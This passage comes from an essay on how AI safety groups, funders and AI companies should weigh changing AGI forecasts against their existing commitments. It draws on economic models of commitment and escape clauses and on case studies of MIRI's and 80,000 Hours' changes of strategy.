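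Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would achieve this, so by its reasoning they should favor early dates, as Jurkovic advises. It is less convinced about funders, because new projects need time to grow and hire before they can use large sums well. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, it tentatively favors scenarios more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in them.

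These estimates are very rough. The contributors said that on a different day they could easily have rated the future most valuable in the 2027 scenario. They also deliberately left aside how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as the 2035 one should still plan mainly for 2027 if their work would reduce risk by the same amount in both, because a factor of three outweighs a factor of 1.5. The November forecasts strengthen this reply.

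Leverage changes the break-even point in the five-year example. If everything achieved before an early AGI counts 50% more, the quick project overtakes the program at a median of 5.7 years. If everything counts 50% more when AGI comes late, the quick project overtakes the program at 3.3 years. This 2.4-year difference is larger than the two years by which Jurkovic moved his median in November.

### Plans that should not need a forecast

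Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development object to revising plans when forecasts change. They believe that the risk has been too high and too close for years, so people should do the same thing whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2032. They say a plan that has to change with every new forecast was badly chosen. They also complain that people drop promising projects and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turn out worse, since otherwise people would have chosen them already. When timelines are short, this search substantially lowers a project's expected value. With a median of 15 months, there is a 24% chance that AGI arrives during a six-month search, which reduces the expected value of a project worth 50 to 38.

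But a robust plan can still be a poor choice. The quick project is worth 50 points whatever the date, yet a nonprofit that chose it when the median was eight years away would give up 18 points. Campaigns for a pause also depend on the date more than their supporters suggest. A pause that begins after AI has escaped human control is worth nothing, so someone choosing between six months of lobbying and ten years of building a public movement needs a forecast as much as anyone. The objection is stronger against organizations that reconsider too often. An organization that has worked out its break-even probability can ignore any new forecast that stays on the same side of that threshold.

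### How fast to spend money on AI risk

Funders face a similar choice every year, because money they spend now cannot earn interest or pay for later opportunities. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled a single funder who controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", *S*. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the probability that it goes well is

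*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S*(*t*) − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, in which *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success and *l* sets how steeply the curve rises. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes

∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the timeline forecast and *d* a discount rate, mostly for other catastrophes. These are the average shares of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

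| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges cover cases for which the paper gives more than one figure. When the median moves from 2040 to 2030, spending should rise in every row, but much more if the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When success is hard and AGI is far away, a little money achieves almost nothing, so the funder saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but it has no time to do this if AGI is close.

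Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. That was too low in every case in the table, so a funder in 2022 could know that it should spend faster without settling the date of AGI. With medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% if the median AGI date was 2030, and 15% better if it was 2040.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It leaves out research that other people pay for, which the paper describes as its biggest weakness, and it assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. The paper estimated the total wealth behind effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, at $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which made up more than half of this, collapsed the following month. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working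 on AI safety?* describes another model of all AI safety donors acting together, in which the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year even with early AGI. In both models, shorter timelines can justify faster spending, but for early dates their rates differ by up to a factor of seven.

Neither result shows how a funder should respond to the November 2026 forecasts. The earliest median in Cook and Corlouer's table was about eight years away when they wrote, and some medians are now closer to one year away. Their model also assumes that returns to spending diminish in the same way every year, but a funder with a year left may find few projects that can absorb the money. This shortage of projects is the main reason Forethought gives for funders to look further ahead.

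Cook and Corlouer considered a late warning, which they call a fire alarm. If the funder learns the exact date of AGI's arrival a year ahead and can spend 20% of its money in that year, the outcome is 56% better than with no alarm. The METR assessment gave no exact date, so it is not an alarm in this sense, though it may look like one.

Some reasons for spending quickly have little to do with when AGI arrives. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, partly because of the 2026 midterm elections and because the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI. A forecast of later arrival would not have reopened those opportunities.

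### Plans that fail in neither case

Mowshowitz warns about plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, or only if they come later. The five-year program is the second kind, because it is worth only 10 if AGI comes early. This is true even when the median forecast for AGI is eight years away and the program is the better choice on average.

If every project had to pass the test, nobody would start a PhD or write a book, and the field would have little to offer if AGI came late. Although the probabilities and payoffs are both guesses, which is a reason to be this strict, it makes more sense to apply the test to an organization's or funder's commitments as a whole. A funder that divides its money equally between the program and the quick project gets 75 if AGI is late and 30 if it is early, assuming half the money buys half the result.

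At most, an organization can ask whether its commitment would still do some good if superintelligence arrived early. Requiring the commitment to succeed would be too strict, since Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and wants more time.

Commitments that produce something useful every few months usually make sense whenever AGI arrives. An evaluator that promises to test every major model does useful work whether two or twenty more models appear before AGI. A course that trains a new class each spring will have achieved something even if AGI arrives in its second year. A promise of three years' salary can also make sense regardless of the date, if the researcher is free to change her subject.

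Promising to spend a fixed share of an endowment each year is better than promising to spend all of it by a certain date. A funder that spends 30% of its remaining money each year will have spent about half within two years and will still have 17% after five, even without investment gains. A funder that has promised to spend everything by 2028 will have nothing left if AGI comes in 2035. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some indirect support for fixed shares. In its model, an AI company loses little by committing a constant share of computing power to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works, unless the research also makes AI more capable. The model is about computing power, so it is only suggestive for grants.

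A four-year agenda that publishes nothing until the end fails if AGI arrives before then, but its director may be able to fix this by releasing results as they come. A campaign for a pause that tells the public AGI will arrive in 2027 can fail if AGI arrives later. Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss those who named it, and the campaign would then have less influence while it still had time to succeed.

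## When the gain from changing course exceeds the cost of breaking

For a nonprofit with no commitments, the quick project becomes a better choice than the five-year program once the probability of AGI within five years exceeds 0.56. A nonprofit that has already announced the program, hired staff and accepted fellows also has to consider what it would lose by breaking those commitments, so it needs a higher probability before it switches.

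### Keeping a commitment one would not make today

Suppose that loss is 20, on the scale where the program is worth 100 − 90*p* and the quick project 50. Switching is better than continuing only if

50 − 20 > 100 − 90*p*

so *p* has to exceed 70/90, or about 0.78. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median must be less than about 2.3 years away, compared with 4.3 years for a nonprofit with no commitment. Every 10 points of cost raise the threshold by 0.11. If the fellows were happy to move to the quick project and the cost fell to 5, the threshold would be only 0.61.

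Suppose the nonprofit switches and the forecast then moves later. It might lose another 20 by returning to the program, because it would have to recruit again and let down the people it hired for the quick project. It should go back only if 100 − 90*p* − 20 is more than 50, which means a probability below 0.33 and a median more than about 8.5 years away. Between 0.33 and 0.78, it should carry on with whichever project it is already running. Two nonprofits with the same forecast and the same values can therefore be right to do different things if one made its promises when the median was ten years away and the other when it was two.

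The idea comes from Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), which considers a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should enter only if the price exceeds its running costs by more than the interest on the entry cost, and leave only if the price falls below its running costs by more than the interest on the exit cost. At prices in between, it should stay where it is, whether in the market or out of it. This range is wide even when the costs of entering and leaving are small. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit used this reasoning to explain why firms often keep operating at a loss for long periods.

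At a probability of 0.65, the program is worth 41.5 and the quick project 50, so a nonprofit starting today would choose the quick project. A nonprofit already running the program should continue, because the cost of breaking, 20, reduces its gain from switching to 30. The nonprofit can still avoid that cost by keeping its commitment, so counting it is not the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of the money already spent on it. What the nonprofit has already spent on the program is gone either way and should not count. Half-finished work matters only for what it will produce if someone finishes it. The program's value of 100 already includes that, so a board that also includes the work in the cost of breaking counts it twice.

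### What it is worth to wait

A firm that leaves a market also gives up the chance to see whether the price recovers, which makes Dixit's gap wider than one-off costs alone would. An organization whose forecast has just crossed its threshold is in a similar position. At a probability of 0.8, keeping the program is worth 28 and switching is worth 30, so switching looks slightly better.

But suppose important news is due in six months, such as another assessment by METR. It has a 40% chance of lowering the probability to 0.5 and a 60% chance of raising it to 1.0. (The two average 0.8, as they must if the forecaster uses evidence well.) If the probability falls to 0.5, the nonprofit will keep the program, which will be worth 55. If it rises to 1.0, the nonprofit will switch and get 30. Before any cost of delay, waiting is worth

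0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40

That is 10 more than switching now, so the nonprofit should switch now only if six months' delay costs more than 10.

The main risk of delay is that AGI might arrive before the quick project has achieved anything. With a constant chance of arrival, a probability of 0.8 over five years implies about a 15% chance in the first six months. For a project worth 50, that is an expected loss of about 7, so the nonprofit should wait. The loss would reach 10 after about eight months, so it should not wait for news that is a year away.

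The answer changes if the nonprofit accepts Jurkovic's November forecast, with its 15-month median. The probability of AGI within five years is then 0.94, and keeping the program is worth only 16 points. If the news can still only lower the probability to 0.5 or raise it to 1.0, the lower figure has a one-in-eight chance. Waiting for the news would gain about 3 points, but the six-month delay would lose about 12. A nonprofit that believes this forecast and has most of its program left should switch immediately.

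Delay can be harmful for other reasons. A group that wants a measure in this year's California budget loses its chance if it waits until the budget has passed. People who rely on the commitment will also keep acting on it while the board waits, unless the organization tells them the program is under review.

News is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Since forecasters publish every few months, a board that dislikes hard decisions can always find another forecast to wait for. It can avoid delaying indefinitely by writing down what news it is waiting for, when the news is due, and what probability would make it switch.

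Being able to wait favors keeping the existing arrangement. In *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules*, a government that does not commit to a rule today can still do so later. This makes it more inclined to keep what it has, whether that is a rule or complete freedom, and greater uncertainty strengthens the effect. Uncertainty about AGI is therefore a reason for a company to keep a safety pledge it has already made, but also for a company without a pledge to delay making one.

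### Rules that give way only to large shocks

These calculations assume that an organization will apply its own threshold honestly. Economists have studied what to do when it might not, mostly for central banks. A central bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. But if people know the bank is tempted to do this, they demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A strict rule against inflation solves this problem but stops the bank from helping in a crisis.

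In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) recommended that central banks combine some discretion with a simple rule that anyone can check. The bank follows the rule in normal times and sets it aside after a large shock. In models of this kind, the benefit of responding to a shock grows roughly with the square of its size, but the harm from people expecting a response depends partly on how often they expect one. A bank that responds only to large, rare shocks therefore gets much of the benefit with little of the harm. By the same reasoning, a safety organization should ignore most forecast revisions and reserve the right to break its commitments after a very large one.

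Susanne Lohmann proposed a way for a government to do this in 1992. As Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a fixed cost. The banker acts freely after a small shock, when overruling isn't worth the cost to the government, but gives way after a large one to avoid being overruled. An AI company could similarly put its testing pledge in the hands of a safety officer who cares more about testing than the board does. The board could overrule the officer only by a recorded vote that it has to publish and explain.

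Mihov and Sibert point out that Lohmann's scheme requires the government to choose exactly the right banker and exactly the right cost. People also have to believe that the government will intervene in a crisis and at no other time. The British Treasury, for example, can give the Bank of England instructions in "extreme economic circumstances", but people are unlikely to agree on what those are, and a government might use the power in milder conditions. A safety pledge with an exception for "significant changes in AI timelines" would have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by about half a year or more four times in twelve months, so a company could have claimed the exception every few months.

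Their own proposal is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some members always vote against inflation, and others would like to allow it but want the public to think they are strict. After a small shock, a new member of the second kind votes with the strict ones to build a reputation. After a large shock, that member would rather allow inflation than protect the reputation. The committee therefore tends to respond only to large shocks, and nobody needs the power to overrule it. A safety board could copy the overlapping terms and published votes. But members in their last term have no reason to build a reputation, and if AGI is a year away, every member may feel they are in their last term.

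Escape clauses can also cause the breaks people fear. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to hold their exchange rate but can devalue at a fixed political cost. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they set wages higher, which raises unemployment and makes devaluing more attractive. In one of Obstfeld's examples, a government that people trust devalues in 13.5% of periods and does better than it would with a permanently fixed rate. If people distrust it, the same government facing the same political cost devalues in 44.6% of periods and does worse than with a fixed rate. In another example, a government less inclined to give in devalues almost every time in its worst outcome. Distrust does harm even in years with no devaluation, because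 wages are already too high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy at the time.

The five-year program can fail in the same way. Suppose fellows who expect the nonprofit to cancel it spend part of their time looking for other jobs, so that the program is worth 80 instead of 100 if AGI comes late. At a probability of 0.75, the program is worth 32.5 if the fellows trust the nonprofit and 27.5 if they don't. Switching is worth 30, so with the same forecast, the nonprofit will keep the program if the fellows expect it to and cancel it if they don't.

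### How much to leave to discretion

An organization can also decide in advance how much freedom to keep. Suppose an AI company has promised to test every model for 30 days. Some models differ little from the one before and need less testing. Only the company knows which ones they are, but it also wants to release every model too soon.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyzed this problem for people saving money. In their model:

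1. A person decides which choices to leave open, without yet knowing how much they will need money in the first period.
2. They learn their need, θ, which nobody else can observe.
3. They choose how much to spend and how much to save, but temptation makes them act as if their need were θ/β. The number β is below 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation.

The best rule always includes a minimum amount of savings. Under a further condition, it includes nothing else, and people are free to save any amount above the minimum. The minimum begins to bind at the need θₚ for which

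θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

The left side is the need that the tempted person acts on, and the right side is the average true need among everyone whose need is at least θₚ. Beyond this point, letting people spend more indulges temptation more than it meets real needs. People with the greatest need act as if their need were higher than anyone's could be, so no private information could justify what they want.

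The testing pledge is a mathematically simpler example. Suppose the right number of days to cut from the test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the company always wants to cut 5 days more than it should, and the harm is the square of the error in days. The best limit on cuts is then 15 days. The company wants to exceed this limit only when the right cut is more than 10 days, and the right cuts between 10 and 20 days average 15. The company can choose how many days to cut within the limit, but it has to test every model for at least 15 days.

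If a new forecast makes the company want to cut 8 days too many, the limit on cuts should fall to 12 days, which makes the minimum test longer. If the company wants to cut 10 or more days too many, it should have no freedom at all. Amador and colleagues likewise prove that, in their model, a stronger temptation always calls for a higher minimum. A shorter timeline is therefore an argument for a stricter pledge, unless it gives the company a real reason to test less.

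A simple minimum is not always the best rule, because the further condition fails if people with a moderately high need are much rarer than people with a slightly lower one. The result also assumes that need has an upper limit. For one common distribution without a limit, the best rule is either complete freedom or none, depending on how common extreme needs are. That assumption matters for AGI because nobody knows how extreme an emergency could be.

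Halac and Yared (2016) add an auditor in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. In their model, someone writes a rule for an agent who knows the right action but always wants to go further. An audit costs money and reveals the right action. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely up to a limit and ask for an audit to exceed it. This also restrains agents with ordinary needs, since an audit would expose a false claim of extraordinary ones. Even when audits are very cheap, the best rule does not audit every case.

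In the testing example, suppose an audit does as much harm as a four-day error, a harm of 16. The company can cut 4 days of testing without an audit. If it asks for an audit and the auditor confirms that the right cut is more than 8 days, it cuts exactly the right number. If the right cut turns out to be 8 days or fewer, it must test for the full 30 days.

| Rule | Average harm, including audits |
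|---|---|
| Always cut 10 days | 33.3 |
| Let the company decide | 25.0 |
| Let the company decide, up to 15 days | 16.7 |
| Up to 4 days freely, more than 8 days only after an audit | 11.7 |

Halac and Yared found that when audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests and allow the largest without an audit. But that works only if the rule's writers will stick to it even when the result looks wasteful afterwards. If they won't, a limit with audited exceptions is the best rule whenever audits are worth having. Few safety organizations can promise to enforce a rule that looks wasteful, so the simpler rule suits them better.

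Governments already use rules that allow exceptions under set conditions. World Trade Organization members can set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must show special circumstances to exceed it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*). Until 2010, Germany could exceed its borrowing limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then it has been able to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both the exception and a plan to reduce the extra debt.

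Halac and Yared assume that an audit reveals the truth. An auditor can find out how much a new model differs from the last one and, with more work, estimate how fast a company's models are improving, as METR did in eleven weeks at Anthropic. But nobody can audit a claim that AGI will arrive in 2027. If a company may drop a pledge whenever its own forecast reaches a certain date, it has an escape clause without the verification that makes such clauses safe.

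### How one broken pledge affects the next

A board that considers only the current commitment will underestimate the cost of breaking it. At a probability of 0.85, the five-year program is worth 23.5 points and switching is worth 30, an apparent gain of 6.5. But suppose people who see the nonprofit break this commitment trust its next three less, and each of those is worth 3 points less as a result. The cost of breaking is then 29 points instead of 20, which lowers the value of switching to 21 and raises the threshold probability to 0.88, so the nonprofit should keep the program.

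People can also lose faith in an organization before it breaks a commitment, if they know how readily it would do so. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2000) represents a central bank's credibility by the publicly known probability that it will abandon its plan. A grantee can estimate this probability for a funder that publishes its threshold. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 35% when the funder announces a program. By the rule Carlsmith describes, the chance that a well-made forecast will ever rise to 56% is at most 35/56, or 63%, and the chance that it will ever rise to 78% is at most 45%. If the forecast moves in small steps, the true chances are close to these limits.

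The researcher who would leave a $90,000 job for a three-year grant of $100,000 a year gains $30,000 over the three years if the funder keeps its promise and loses $50,000 if it stops paying after one. If she cares only about the money, she should accept only if the chance of a broken promise is below 37.5%. To be sure of attracting her, the funder would have to set its threshold at 0.93 or higher. A threshold of 0.78 may be best once she has started work, but it could deter her from starting. The funder could instead promise her $30,000 if it ends the grant early. She would then accept any chance of an early end below 60%, and the funder could keep the 0.78 threshold.

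Some broken commitments do more damage than others. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), Lohmann argues that promises bind governments because an audience will punish them for breaking their word, and that audiences differ in what they can forgive. Voters notice when their government devalues the currency, but few follow monetary policy closely enough to judge its reasons, whereas specialists who watch a central bank's money supply targets can tell a justified change from an excuse. A nonprofit whose commitments matter mainly to a few well-informed grantees may therefore lose little by a break it can justify. An AI company that drops a widely publicized safety pledge should expect many people to remember that it broke the pledge but not why.

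An organization also has less reputational reason to keep a promise when it expects its reputation to matter for less time. According to *Credible Forward Guidance*, concern for its reputation can lead a central bank to keep a burdensome promise if it expects to need similar promises often enough and a lost reputation would take long enough to recover. Suppose an organization makes one pledge a year and expects its reputation to be worthless after AGI. It can expect to make about eleven more pledges if its median forecast for AGI is eight years away, but only between one and two if the median is 15 months away. If breaking a pledge now would make each later one worth 3 points less, the total reputational loss is 33 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

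The last few pledges before AGI may matter far more than earlier ones. If a government or a competitor has to decide in the final year whether to trust a company's promise to hold back, a promise the company broke the year before could do serious harm. Breaking a promise also harms other organizations, since outsiders who have seen one safety group break its word will trust the rest less, and no single board has much reason to consider that harm.

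### When a forecast reaches every company at once

METR published its assessment in November 2026, so every AI company could read it. If a forecast leads one company to want to drop a safety pledge, the others will probably want to as well, and each has to consider what the others will do.

Suppose two companies have pledged to test their models, and each gets a payoff of 20 if both keep the pledge. If a company drops its pledge, the added risk of an accident lowers each company's payoff by 6. If only one drops it, that company also gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 10. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

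| | B keeps its pledge | B drops its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pledge | 20, 20 | 4, 24 |
| A drops its pledge | 24, 4 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A gets 4 more by dropping its pledge, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop their pledges and get 8 each, when they would have had 20 each if both had kept them. Neither gains a lead, because their moves cancel out.

Before the forecast, a lead might have been worth only 4. A company would then have received 18 if it alone dropped its pledge and 10 if it alone kept it. Keeping the pledge would have been better for each company, whatever the other did. The forecast changed the outcome by making a lead more valuable, although testing was no less useful than before. In this example, the companies drop their pledges once a lead is worth more than 6, which is the share of the added risk that each company bears itself.

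Companies can end up better off when they all drop their pledges. If each company also saved 13 by not testing, both would end up with 21, slightly more than before, and the pledges would probably not be worth keeping. Everyone loses when each company's gain comes mainly from getting ahead of the other, since they cannot both be ahead. A board can test for this by asking whether it would still want to drop its pledge if it knew all its competitors would do the same.

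Fear of falling behind can be enough to make a company drop its pledge. Suppose a lead is still worth only 4, but falling behind costs 8. Each company will then keep its pledge if it expects the other to (20 instead of 18) and drop it if it expects the other to drop it (8 instead of 6). As with Obstfeld's exchange rates, either expectation is self-fulfilling. A company that thinks a forecast is nonsense may still drop its pledge because it expects a competitor to believe the forecast.

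In the original table, a penalty of more than 4 for breaking the pledge would lead both companies to keep it. Damage to a company's reputation might normally be such a penalty, because customers and staff can leave a company that breaks its pledge for a competitor that has kept its own. When all the companies break their pledges in the same month, there is no such competitor, so the penalty shrinks when it is most needed. A legal penalty would not depend on what the other companies did.

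A company can reply that keeping a pledge alone may achieve nothing, and Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own unilateral pledges. Suppose two companies have pledged to test their models, and each untested model has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The risk is 19% if both drop their pledges and 10% if only one does, so the company that keeps its pledge nearly halves the risk. But suppose instead that only the first company to build a powerful enough model can cause the disaster. If the careful company falls behind, the risk is 10% whether or not it tests. It has then given up its lead, and the chance to be first with a tested model, without making anyone safer.

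This reply is sound for some pledges, but companies can easily apply it too widely. It applies once competitors have dropped their pledges, or are certain to. If each company acts on a guess that the others will drop theirs, they can all end up at 8 when they would all have preferred 20. The reply is also a better argument for a conditional promise, to test for as long as competitors do, than for no promise at all. And it doesn't apply to pledges that are useful whatever competitors do. A company that publishes reports on its models' risks gives governments and researchers information they would not otherwise have, even if no other company publishes any. A researcher who left her job for a three-year grant needs the salary whether or not other funders have stopped paying their grantees.

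## Reversals by research groups and nonprofits

Research groups, nonprofits and funders in AI safety have changed course many times while AGI forecasts were changing. In the best-documented cases, they dropped plans they had not pledged to carry out, though other people had sometimes come to rely on those plans. A new forecast was often one of the reasons, but seldom the only one.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

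Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such an AI safe and decided that this assumption was wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to the problem of alignment. It dropped its original plan because its only reason for hurrying had gone, not because a forecast had changed.

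For some years MIRI mainly built up communities of people interested in these risks, and from 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In 2017 it gave a revised forecast as one reason for changing course. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think early AGI more likely, partly because DeepMind's AlphaGo had overtaken the best human Go players within months and without any large conceptual advance. Staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that it would not arrive by then.

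MIRI concluded that it should work more closely with existing AI companies, since fewer new ones would have time to become important. It also wanted research that could produce useful results sooner and was suited to AI that resembled the machine learning of the day. It said it had already been making both changes for other reasons and was now making them faster.

The new research was exploratory, and MIRI kept it private, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner. MIRI called its five-year plans "fairly uncertain" and said it would decide in the autumn how much more to invest in the research. It told donors it would continue with agent foundations at the same time. This was a plan, but a growing number of people came to depend on it. MIRI expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017 and was spending more than $7.4 million a year by 2020.

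In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

Soares gave slow progress, relative to how far off AGI might be, as part of the reason for losing hope. But he did not report any change in when AGI was expected, and was comparing disappointing results with a deadline MIRI already had. MIRI might have persisted if it had expected several more decades, so its forecast mattered to the decision even though a revised forecast did not cause it.

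Some researchers left because the new direction did not suit them, while others tried to rescue the old work or moved on to new experiments. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $903,000. MIRI told its funders publicly that the research had not worked, which kept donors from unknowingly funding work its leaders no longer believed in. It still accepted donations but held no formal fundraiser that winter, because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

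### MIRI's turn to policy in 2024

MIRI spent most of the next three years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan he knew of.

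He said MIRI changed course because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that the public and policymakers would listen. Timelines contributed to the loss of hope. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and suggested that dangerous AGI might need few further advances in algorithms. Bourgon noted, however, that MIRI's timelines were already short.

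MIRI's timelines also left time for substantial research. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median answer was that AGI was nine years away. If we treat that as a median forecast and assume the same chance of arrival each year, a five-year program that pays off at the end would keep 2^(−5/9), or 68%, of the value it would have if AGI were certain to come later. A loss of 32% would not normally make an organization give up its main activity. MIRI's leaders had a stronger reason to do so. They thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress on the hardest parts of alignment, and research that fails is worth little no matter when AGI arrives.

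MIRI had previously put more hope in technical work because an international agreement looked so difficult, but political action began to look more feasible in 2023. In March, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

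Timelines were probably the least important of the three influences. MIRI had so little faith left in its research that the policy opening would have given it good reason to change course even if its forecast had stayed the same. Without that opening, a shorter timeline would have made the research look worse but given MIRI no promising alternative. One member of the organization dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should redirect this work toward safety standards and regulation.

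The people most exposed to MIRI's change of direction were the researchers it had hired for technical work and the donors who had paid for that work. At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many of its 2019 research funders would also support policy work. A year later, it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI was still working mainly to persuade governments and the public.

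### 80,000 Hours and its shift toward AGI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, for years covered many causes, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. In early 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on helping the world handle AGI. The first reason it gives in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is that AGI might plausibly arrive soon, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. It also wanted to act before governments settled on laws and norms for AGI, and thought it was well placed to bring in people who could help.

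80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the forecast mainly changed how urgently it acted on that priority. It had already responded to shorter timelines once, in 2023, when it restarted a headhunting program that found candidates for important jobs. It had paused the program in 2021 because advising people directly seemed to do more good for the money. It restarted the program partly because work that produces results quickly had become more attractive, but also because there were more jobs to fill and it knew more people who could fill them. In a review of its work, 80,000 Hours (2025) found that the restarted program had made some difference to 24 placements, from 491 searches.

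80,000 Hours acknowledged some of the drawbacks of the shift in its 2025 announcement. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it expected those fields to become more neglected as a result. It would also do less to build the wider effective altruism community. It called the shift a bet that might not succeed. It kept its old articles online and recommended other careers services.

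Many readers objected in the comments under 80,000 Hours' original announcement. An organizer of a student group at the University of Chicago said the group had always asked people finishing its introductory course to sign up for the nonprofit's individual career advice, but would now probably stop and did not yet know where to send them. The organizers had already felt uneasy about presenting the service as useful for every cause when they knew its advisers leaned toward AI. Another commenter feared that newcomers would now feel tricked, because whatever advice they started with would eventually lead to AI. A third thought the change was an improvement, because advisers with strong views should state them openly.

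80,000 Hours had never promised the student groups anything, so it broke no commitment to them. But they had built part of their courses around its service, and they learned of the change when everyone else did. A few months' notice or a referral arrangement with another adviser would have served them better.

Other critics thought the decision itself was mistaken. One argued that an organization that attracts people through a general wish to do good should not commit entirely to one cause, and cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have become involved if the movement had not worked on their top cause. The critic also pointed out that although timelines had shortened, the case for AGI being an existential risk had not obviously become stronger. Many arguments from timelines have an important gap here, because a forecast that AGI will come sooner makes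 work on it more urgent but is not direct evidence of how dangerous AGI will be or how much a careers service can do about it.

Another critic proposed putting the AI work in a sister organization and keeping the old name for general advice, since a new group could not quickly replace thirteen years of public trust and search rankings. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website, but that a new organization would take a lot of work and the shift was urgent. They also thought the existing website failed to tell readers what its staff believed about the most important problem in the world. This argument about honesty is the stronger one, because someone planning a forty-year career would want to know that the adviser expects AGI within ten years, whichever website the advice appears on. Urgency is a less convincing objection to a sister organization, since a forecast of plausible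 AGI by 2030 still left several years to set one up.

By late 2025 the organization had grown to 50 staff. People spent more than twice as many hours with its material in the first part of that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos, including one about the *AI 2027* scenario. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its review was more positive than a fuller one would have been.

80,000 Hours then lengthened its forecast but did not change its strategy. Until January 2026, its strategy page gave "AGI by 2030" as the plausible date. It changed this to "within the next decade" and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half.

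That could be the inertia that Dixit's work on entry and exit would predict, and 80,000 Hours had said it would set a "reasonably high threshold" for another change. The date may also have mattered less than the announcement implied. If AI was the most important problem either way, AGI in 2033 would justify nearly the same strategy as AGI in 2029.

### Funders that cited faster progress

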